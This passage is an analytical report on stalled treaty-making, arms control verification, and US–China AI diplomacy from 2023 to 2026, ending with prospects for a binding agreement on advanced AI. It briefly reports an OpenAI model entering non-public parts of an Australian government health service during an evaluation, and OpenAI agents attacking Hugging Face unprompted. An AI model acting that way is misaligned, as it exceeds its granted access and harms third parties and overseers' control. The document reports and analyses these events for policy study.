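Pauwelyn and colleagues found no new treaties for 2011, 2012 and 2013. As their own article shows, the count should include the Arms Trade Treaty, on sales of conventional weapons, which the General Assembly adopted on 2 April 2013. Governments have since agreed global treaties on mercury (2013), climate (Paris, 2015), a ban on nuclear weapons (2017), the high seas (2023) and cybercrime (2024).

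Those six are only the best-known treaties. Adding commercial and technical ones would lengthen the list, so it cannot be compared directly with the decade totals. But at the pace of the 1990s, there would have been nearly fifty new treaties between 2013 and 2026, and the list would have to be several times longer to come close.

The great powers have stayed out of treaties that affect their weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty, and Russia never signed the Arms Trade Treaty.

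### Is great-power rivalry the brake?

In *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*, Kravik (2021), a lawyer in the Norwegian foreign ministry, argues that the main obstacle to new treaties is that the traditional great powers can no longer negotiate binding rules with one another. Kravik links this to the declining influence of the United States and its allies, and not to a loss of interest among governments, which still regularly propose treaties on subjects from space weapons to the treatment of prisoners in civil wars. Kravik predicts that new global treaties with real regulatory effect will be rare until great-power competition ends or settles into a new pattern.

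Kravik treats the law of the sea as an exception for three reasons. Nearly all states accept its basic principles. It spreads rights and duties fairly evenly, so smaller countries can combine to move talks along even when a great power objects. Its negotiators have also avoided forums where every decision needs consensus. The high seas treaty, still under negotiation when the article appeared, was finished two years later, which counts in the argument's favour.

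The need for consensus did delay several of the talks in the table, including those on the complete test ban. But when governments leave a consensus forum, major powers may not join the treaty they write. When talks on cluster bombs stalled in one such forum, a group of governments wrote their own treaty in 2008, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out of it. Kravik accepts that a treaty that key states boycott will rarely do much to regulate the world.

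The cybercrime treaty is harder to fit into this argument. The General Assembly opened negotiations on it in 2019 over the objections of the United States and the European Union, and adopted it in December 2024, in the third year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. Rivals could still complete a binding global treaty, but this one deals mainly with police cooperation and does not limit what any government can build.

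The larger difficulty is that rivalry cannot explain why the number of new treaties fell, though it may well explain why the number has not recovered. The number was already falling in the late 1990s, and the steepest part of the decline came before Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

Pauwelyn and colleagues put more weight on saturation. By 2000 most major subjects already had a treaty, and governments could carry on the work through protocols, amendments and decisions by the members, who have taken hundreds of such decisions under the Montreal Protocol. Pauwelyn and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of this explanation. If governments had simply moved from writing new treaties to extending old ones, the broader count, which includes protocols and amendments, should have stayed fairly steady. It fell by 29 per cent between the 1990s and the 2000s, while new treaties fell by 46 per cent.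 Saturation therefore seems to account for part of the decline, but far from all of it.

The article's other main explanation is a turn to informal agreements, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. German ministries have instructions to check, before drafting a treaty, whether a non-binding understanding would be enough. Canada often prefers non-binding instruments for routine or technical matters. The article also mentions the financial crisis that began in 2007 and a backlash among states that felt international rules intruded on their domestic law. It adds that the rise of new powers such as China, India and Brazil made it harder to find terms that everyone would accept.

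The shift toward informal agreements is hard to measure because nobody keeps a complete register of agreements that are not treaties. American records do rule out one version of it, in which presidents replaced treaties with other legally binding agreements that don't need the Senate's two-thirds vote. If that had happened, the number of these agreements should have grown, but it fell from 313 in 2006 to 203 in 2012.

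*Multilateralism's Life Cycle* offers a more hopeful reading. It suggests that the turn against international institutions reflects their success, because they helped to spread wealth and stability and the world they changed now needs different arrangements. This resembles the saturation explanation but adds a reason why the old institutions should fit less well over time. It is also compatible with Kravik's argument, because the spread of wealth helped new rivals become strong enough to refuse.

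### Upheaval and uncertainty

Vaynman counted arms control agreements alone and identified about 225 since 1713. That is fewer than one a year, and only somewhat more common than wars between states. Her broad definition includes demilitarised zones, notices of military exercises and limits that victors imposed on the defeated, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles.

In Vaynman's theory, agreements become more likely when a government grows less sure how its rival will behave. If it is almost sure the rival will hold back, an informal understanding is enough, and if it is almost sure the rival will cheat, no treaty is worth signing. A government that used to trust its rival signs a formal agreement with light reporting, which Vaynman calls hedging. One that expected cheating accepts a deal only with intrusive inspections, which she calls risking.

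Invented numbers can illustrate the second route. Suppose a government gains 10 from a deal if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the government loses 10 without inspectors but only 3 with them, because they catch the cheating early. Admitting inspectors also loses it 1 in secrecy, whether or not the rival cheats. If the government thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of cheating, a deal with inspectors is worth 1 − 2.7 − 1, or −2.7, and it refuses. If the chance falls to 60 per cent, the same deal is worth 4 − 1.8 − 1, or 1.2, while a deal without inspectors is worth −2. The government is now willing to sign a deal with inspectors, although it still thinks cheating is more likely than not.

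Domestic upheaval tends to weaken other governments' firm beliefs about a country. A new leader or a wave of unrest may or may not change its foreign policy, and other governments usually cannot tell in advance. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were trying to work out what President Reagan's falling popularity meant for American policy, so the doubts that Vaynman thinks helped the INF Treaty probably existed on both sides. On this account, rivals can agree once they can no longer rule out that relations have improved, whereas the détente view holds that they agree once they know relations have improved.

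In her 2014 dissertation, Vaynman tested the theory on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. To avoid studying only successes, she compared pairs of states that signed agreements with pairs that did not. In statistical models that controlled for other influences on arms control, an agreement was more likely when one state in the pair had a change of leadership or a period of public unrest. She also tested how such upheaval affected the amount of information the parties agreed to share. As the theory predicts, the effect depended on the two states' earlier relations.

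Her case studies also cover countries other than the superpowers. India and Pakistan promised in 1999 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, after changes of leadership in both countries and a modest détente, which she treats as hedging. Egypt and Israel made peace in 1979 after food riots in Egypt and a change of government in Israel. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 followed the election of a new Iranian president.

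This is the best evidence that the timing of agreements depends on more than the balance of power or the warmth of relations, but it is a limited guide to particular cases. Agreements remain rare even when upheaval makes them more likely, and a hotline between neighbours counts the same in the data as the destruction of a class of missiles. The finding also covers only the signing of agreements, and upheaval can end them too. New START followed the arrival of new presidents in Moscow and Washington, as the theory would suggest. But a new American president also rejected Kyoto and the biological weapons protocol in 2001 and withdrew from the ABM Treaty the following year, and the military's growing hold on Japanese politics ended the naval limits of the 1930s.

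Domestic politics also determines whether a signed treaty becomes binding. Opposition in the US Senate helped to keep SALT II, Kyoto and the comprehensive nuclear test ban from binding the United States. *Ratification Premium*, a study of arms control and American politics, finds that leaders with a dovish reputation can overcome such opposition by offering side payments to sceptics. President Obama won Senate approval for New START while promising money to modernise the nuclear arsenal. The hegemony and détente views explain little about such bargains.

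### Treaties that ask for little

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, gives a reason to distrust any count of agreements. It argues that states obey most treaties without anyone punishing them because most treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. Other scholars had taken this compliance as evidence that enforcement matters little. The paper proposes judging an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. States can gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so deterring them takes stronger punishment. A perfect record of compliance may therefore be a sign that a treaty is shallow.

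Several rows of the table fit this description. The United States gave up biological weapons before it signed the ban, and announced the Moscow Treaty's cuts before it negotiated them. Congress ordered cuts in HFCs nearly two years before the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment. When New START took effect in 2011, Russia already had fewer deployed warheads than the treaty allowed. Kigali and New START still count as real limits because China had to cut back under Kigali and the United States under New START, but a stricter reader might exclude them. Nobody can be sure how many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have built a bomb without it.

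Vaynman's statistics do not rebut the objection that arms control merely reflects what powerful states already want. She sets that objection aside in her book and asks when those states sign agreements, assuming that restraint can benefit both sides.

The objection is weaker against treaties that change after governments sign them. Within six years, the 1979 convention on air pollution had led to a binding agreement to cut sulphur emissions. The members of the Montreal Protocol took less than three years to replace their agreed 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a commitment to phase them out completely.

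## US–China talks on AI, 2023–2026

The United States and China have been discussing the risks of advanced AI since November 2023, first under President Biden and then under President Trump. They have signed a shared warning, made a promise about nuclear weapons, and announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. None of this is legally binding, neither country has had to give anything up, and they have no agreed way to check on each other. Most of it exists only in separate announcements by each government, which do not always match.

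| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Joint declaration on the risks of advanced AI | Same text |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Almost the same words |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "protocol" on AI, mentioned by the treasury secretary but missing from the fact sheet | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
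| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue" and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in major military decisions | Xi called for AI to stay under human control |

### From Bletchley to Geneva

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and meet again, but the declaration set no limits and created no monitoring body. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies to test new models before release.

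US–China relations were recovering from a bad year, in which an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon and Washington tightened its export controls on chips. Two weeks after the AI summit at Bletchley Park, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Fudan University in Shanghai traces the official dialogue to that meeting.

The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the day Biden announced a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars. The two delegations issued no joint statement. By their own accounts, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry and wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, found no concrete outcome and compared the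 meeting to "setting up the table". The two governments co-sponsored each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI that year, but these were not binding.

### The promise about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi met in Lima, Peru. According to each government's own summary of the meeting, the leaders affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Neither side signed a document.

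The Lima statement is the most specific commitment that both governments have confirmed, but it probably didn't require either of them to change its plans. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise in 2022, and China was not known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles. The statement is shallow by the standard of depth that Downs and his colleagues proposed. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because a country's nuclear command system is among its best-guarded secrets. A leader could keep the promise while relying on an AI system's warning that an attack had begun.

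China was more cautious about wider commitments. In September 2024 it declined to endorse a non-binding document on military AI that about sixty governments, including the United States, supported at a conference in Seoul.

The official talks then stopped, and according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026), by a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the gap remarkable given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents. The tariff war of spring 2025 explains part of the gap. But the two sides had agreed in August 2024 to hold a second round, and it had not taken place by the time Biden left office, although relations were fairly steady. So an easing of tension was not enough to keep the talks going.

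### Why the talks resumed in 2026

The presidents' truce of October 2025 covered tariffs as well as rare earths and blacklists. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* (2025) reported that the United States cut one set of tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspended higher ones until 10 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would always be rivals but could do some things together, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025).

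Then the AI company Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Before the May summit, Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the most advanced models had found weaknesses experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Bessent warned that criminals could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale.

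In the Stanford DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype or an excuse to deny China access. They later worried that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this worry gave Beijing a real interest in rules on misuse and crisis communication, but China also hopes to use AI agents to leap ahead, so she expects it will probably pursue rules and faster development together.

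Better relations and a shared danger both came before the new talks, so this case does not show which mattered more. The truce had lasted more than six months without official talks on AI, which suggests that Mythos made a difference. But the May summit was also the two presidents' first meeting since they agreed to the truce.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

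Bessent promised a "protocol" on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). This narrow aim suited both governments because it targeted terrorists and criminals, much as the superpowers' Non-Proliferation Treaty was directed mainly at other countries. Neither government published the protocol.

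Bessent's reason for the talks also resembles the argument from hegemony. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he doubted there would be any discussions if China were leading the race, and that he said the United States would write its own practices and values into the result and take them to the rest of the world. Asia Times (2026) reported the opposite view from Chinese state media and commentators, who believe Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Each side offered an explanation that flatters it, so neither explanation is good evidence of why the talks began.

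Relations were tense in the months before the next summit. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to withdraw two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, and was considering restrictions on American companies' use of Chinese models. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected the first round of talks to achieve little beyond agreement on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model.

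### Washington, September 2026

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end. The meeting seems to have been the first round of the new dialogue, because both governments called the round planned for November the "next exchange". Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

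Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. Both describe a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American version calls the technology "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) says both sides agreed to use the term, but the Chinese version still uses "AI". The American text promises the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese text "in" November.

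The summit also sped up work on crisis communication between the two countries' militaries. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

Both governments had been hostile to slowing AI down. Earlier in September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower development and said it would need cooperation with China, while warning against letting China dominate the technology. Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Each government suspected that a warning about a shared danger was a trick by the other side. Such suspicion makes it harder to act on the danger even when both fear it.

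China's position softened more. At the summit, Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He proposed continuing the dialogue and jointly guarding against malicious use. On 28 September a Chinese official called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Xi did not say what China would stop doing, and his government had not publicly proposed a limit on its own companies' models.

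Trump agreed to the channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He had told reporters that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe but their belief in AI's competitive value made joint action very difficult.

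### Is the incident channel working?

The public does not know which incidents warrant an alert through the channel, who will answer it, or what a government should do after receiving it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted the lack of an alert threshold the day after the announcement, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reported that there was still none on 17 November.

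Reporters have compared the channel to the 1963 US–Soviet hotline. The hotline needed no list of qualifying events, because the leaders decided for themselves when to use it. Bessent described a more demanding arrangement, a direct way for each government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. A closer precedent is a 1971 US–Soviet agreement that obliged each side to tell the other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, a kind of event both governments understood.

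An AI incident is harder to recognise. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an OpenAI training and evaluation exercise. The company said it had found no evidence that individual records were exposed. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said whether an event like this would require an alert, or whether it would matter that the target was in a third country. Washington would also have to hear about it from the company first. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

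The people running the talks may not be able to settle these details. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both countries the officials who know how to test AI models often lack political authority, while those with authority lack technical knowledge. Because Bessent and He Lifeng are their governments' chief trade negotiators, the AI talks have access to the two presidents but are also tied to the trade dispute. Kissinger's policy of linkage similarly exposed arms talks to disputes over other subjects.

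On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary listed neither subject. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, the approach American engineers took when they designed the scanner for Soviet missile containers.

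It is unclear whether the round planned for November took place. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the leaders' talks there would advance the dialogue. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date, and neither seems to have publicly confirmed a round by early December. The delegations may have discussed AI in Shenzhen and counted that as the round, but neither government has said so.

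### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved, according to AsiaOne.

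These are three different promises. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, while the third might require only that a general approve the operation at the start. Bessent also did not say what counts as a major operation. The Lima statement covered a single decision that would fall to a president. The Shenzhen promise could cover thousands of weapons and staff systems, so its exact wording matters much more, but neither government has published any text.

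The Chinese record does not confirm the agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions. It also records a joint decision to draw up an "action plan" for what both governments call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Beijing may accept Bessent's account and have left it out of a short summary. But both governments published the Lima commitment, while the only evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is a television interview with Bessent, the US treasury secretary.

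Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Satellites cannot show whether a person or a program gave an order. Inspectors would have to examine the software and its records, which would reveal how the inspected country fights. Bessent did not mention any way to verify compliance.

### A fragile détente

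Xi and Trump expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Junmin Wang, a sociologist writing for DigiChina, describes the two countries as emerging from the lowest point in their relations in about half a century. The easing fits the definition of détente because it is deliberate and the rivalry continues. Bessent says the United States wants to "de-risk" its trade with China without cutting it off.

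Analysts call this détente fragile partly because it rests on a temporary bargain. Triolo argues in DigiChina that the Beijing summit was mainly meant to reaffirm that neither side would escalate its export controls, and that the two sides did not appear to do so. The original tariff suspension was due to end on 10 November. By 20 November the presidents had announced neither a lasting replacement nor the planned tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each country's goods. CNA also cites changing politics in Washington, where Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections. Triolo thinks the détente will last only if both presidents restrain the hardliners at home.

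The two governments are also competing over the technology they are discussing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced its limits on renting AI chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that the promise about military decisions had nothing to do with this competition, but a country that fears falling behind has a reason to automate its forces faster.

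Taiwan connects the dispute over chips to the risk of war because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips and Beijing claims the island as its territory. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a contributor to DigiChina, argues that Trump cannot reduce American support for Taiwan without endangering the American AI industry. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid a major disruption in relations. According to the Chinese account, Trump replied that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence.

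The two presidents' meeting with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen was part of the same diplomacy. Besides the declaration on nuclear war, it produced an agreement on energy despite disagreements over Ukraine, Iran and trade, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Other governments have tried to write wider rules, but the United States and China have rarely supported them together. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused.

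Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. American and Chinese leaders had accepted a channel for alerts between themselves only six weeks earlier, so objections to sharing alerts cannot fully explain why the two countries stayed out. The US government's dislike of international rules on AI probably explains its absence better, while China's reasons are less clear.

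Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Beijing has long said that the UN should lead on AI governance, so it can welcome the idea without accepting any particular limit. The American government had already rejected it. It voted in February 2026 against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, and it has asked the G20 not to govern the technology. Guterres cannot make any government negotiate, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, eleven months before his deadline.

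## What the record suggests about a binding agreement on advanced AI

A binding agreement on advanced AI would legally oblige the United States and China to limit the capabilities of the systems they build. Relations between them in 2026 resemble the mixed years of the Cold War, when tension had eased but the rivalry went on. In similarly mixed periods, great powers gave something up under the battleship limits of 1922 and the test ban of 1963, and each government could check the others' compliance without inspectors. The hardest question is whether compliance with AI limits could be checked that way. In some cases, agreement was also helped by a shared danger, a common wish to keep other countries from getting the technology, a small gap between the rivals, limits that required only small sacrifices, and support at home.

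### A danger that would also hit the winner

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a US–China race to build AI more capable than people. One country could be overtaken by the other, uncertainty about who was ahead could lead to war, or both could lose control of the systems they had built. The risk of losing control gives both countries a reason to slow down, but the fear of being overtaken gives each a reason to speed up.

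Unlike an atomic bomb, a very capable AI might escape its makers' control. In 1946 Stalin seems to have feared neither the bomb nor the arms race. If today's leaders believed that they could lose control of such an AI, they would have less to gain from building one in secret, and a better basis for agreement than the superpowers had on missiles.

Many researchers take the danger seriously. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, once AI could outperform people at every task. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that governments ready to negotiate would fear AI about as much as the nuclear powers feared nuclear war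 in the 1960s. Finke's evidence is a 2023 statement signed by leading AI figures from the United States and China, but most of them were scientists and executives. Trump and Xi have not offered to limit their own countries' models.

### What another government could count

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips working together. This is the part of AI that most resembles a battleship, because it is hard to hide. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a data centre used for this training needs a lot of power, cooling and fast connections between its chips, and depends on a small number of suppliers. Satellites can find the building but cannot show what the chips are doing. To learn that, another government would need the operator's records, devices in the chips that report how they are used, or inspectors.

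A count of chips would miss several ways to get a more capable model. Better algorithms let a developer get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a training run within the limit could still produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent. A developer could also hide a cluster of chips, or divide one run among several companies or countries. Daley adds that a finished model can become more capable if it gets more computing time for each answer, which a limit on training would not cover.

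There is also no agreed test of whether a model is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with missile inspections, which relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check independently. Methods for reading a model's inner workings do not yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept. A rule about the size of training runs would therefore be much easier to verify than a rule about what models can do.

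### When civilian and military uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies are harder to limit than others. It classifies 24 weapon technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and industry use them. If the uses look alike, governments need closer inspection to catch cheating. If the technology is widely used, each inspection reveals more information unrelated to the agreement.

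| | Few uses | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: limits checked from outside or by restricted inspections |
| **Versions look alike** | Nuclear and chemical technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, spacecraft since 1970: almost no limits |

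One history of the missile talks gives another reason why the 1964 freeze failed and the 1972 agreement did not. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, the space rockets had grown larger, and American intelligence could tell them apart.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Bad relations cannot explain the failure of the last round, which came in the same years that the two governments accepted inspections of their missiles.

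Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the bottom right-hand corner of the table, which they call a "dead zone." Inspectors could tell that a system was military only from its software, and access to that software could expose other weapons and commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe expect the obstacles to limits on military AI to be insurmountable, so they suggest rules on how governments behave instead. They accept that a government could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

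This conclusion is less secure for AI than for spacecraft. Vaynman and Volpe's study left out technologies that only enable other weapons, which is how they describe AI, so they are extending their findings to a case they did not examine. A cap on the size of training runs would also avoid the need to tell military from civilian uses, because it would apply to both. The Acheson–Lilienthal report took this approach in 1946 when it proposed to outlaw every dangerous plant outside the international authority, whatever its purpose.

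Monitoring a cap would still expose secrets. One data centre may serve researchers, paying customers and intelligence agencies. Daley notes that a monitor could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Daley wants equipment that reports only whether a run broke the rule and lets the inspected country see what the monitor collected. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the method would work against a hostile state.

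Better analysis may not help either. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that improved monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier, because it can sharpen the trade-off between transparency and security. Daley expects AI to make this trade-off worse. An AI system could combine harmless-looking reports on chip use with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power consumption to work out a laboratory's schedule. The inspected country would then allow less access, while its rival, less sure of compliance, would ask for more. Opponents at home could use the remaining doubt to reject the agreement, as American opponents of a complete test ban did with decoupling.

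### Faster progress needs better detection

The speed of AI development makes compliance with an agreement harder to check, as Coe and Vaynman's model of missile limits can illustrate. In a hypothetical missile example, each period of secret work had a 10 per cent chance of producing the weapon, so the watching state needed about a 12 per cent chance of detecting work that had not yet succeeded.

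Suppose the chance of a decisive gain from AI is 30 per cent per period and nothing else changes. The temptation to cheat rises to 0.95 × 0.3 × 9 − 0.05, or about 2.5. The expected punishment is 0.95 × (0.3 + 0.7τ) × 4, where τ is the chance of detection. The two are equal when τ is about 52 per cent. If the chance of success were above about 45 per cent, even certain detection would not deter cheating, because the expected gain would exceed the largest punishment the other side could impose.

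More frequent checks would help by leaving less time for secret work between them. This is why Daley wants reporting during a model's training. Discovering a banned run after the developer has finished and copied the model would be too late to stop it.

Fear of losing control of AI would also make an agreement easier to maintain. If a government valued secret success at 6 instead of 9 because the system might escape its makers, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 52 per cent to about 20 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, or whether a lead in AI would last long enough to be decisive.

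### Outsiders, the gap and the cost

The US and Chinese governments already want to keep dangerous models from terrorists and criminals. But some AI companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. No government can recall a model after publication. A deal to keep the most dangerous models from criminals would have to restrict what companies in both countries publish.

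Control over chips is the obvious tool for keeping other countries from developing advanced AI, but the United States is using it against China. In 1975, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the group that controlled nuclear exports.

Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months. That is small compared with the gap in 1946, when only one side had the bomb. But the two countries have no accepted unit for comparing their strength in AI, whereas the naval powers of 1921 had one for their fleets. Computing power comes closest, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting".

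Any limit would also have to deal with the American lead over China. A common ceiling would let China catch up, and Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up that lead. A freeze at present levels would make China's disadvantage permanent, as the missile freeze proposed in 1964 would have done with the Soviet Union's. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Boudreaux's argument that rivals will not see such terms as fair and that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for this reason.

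Low cost is the test that AI most clearly fails. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the limits they propose would sacrifice useful AI and hurt industry and financial markets. In this respect, a strict cap looks more like the Kyoto Protocol than the Montreal Protocol, though a promise to report accidents would cost little.

### What AI companies have proposed

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies are building advanced AI. But companies also helped shape the chemical weapons ban and the Montreal Protocol.

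In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to ask for limits. The first was Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who published a three-step plan in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. One reason was that AI was speeding up AI development. Another was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without being told to.

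*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments and audits and limit the speed of AI development. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. China would probably object to accepting limits from a rival that was also restricting its access to chips.

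On 23 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that the common measure would be perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts text. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that safeguards would have to be in place before each step up.

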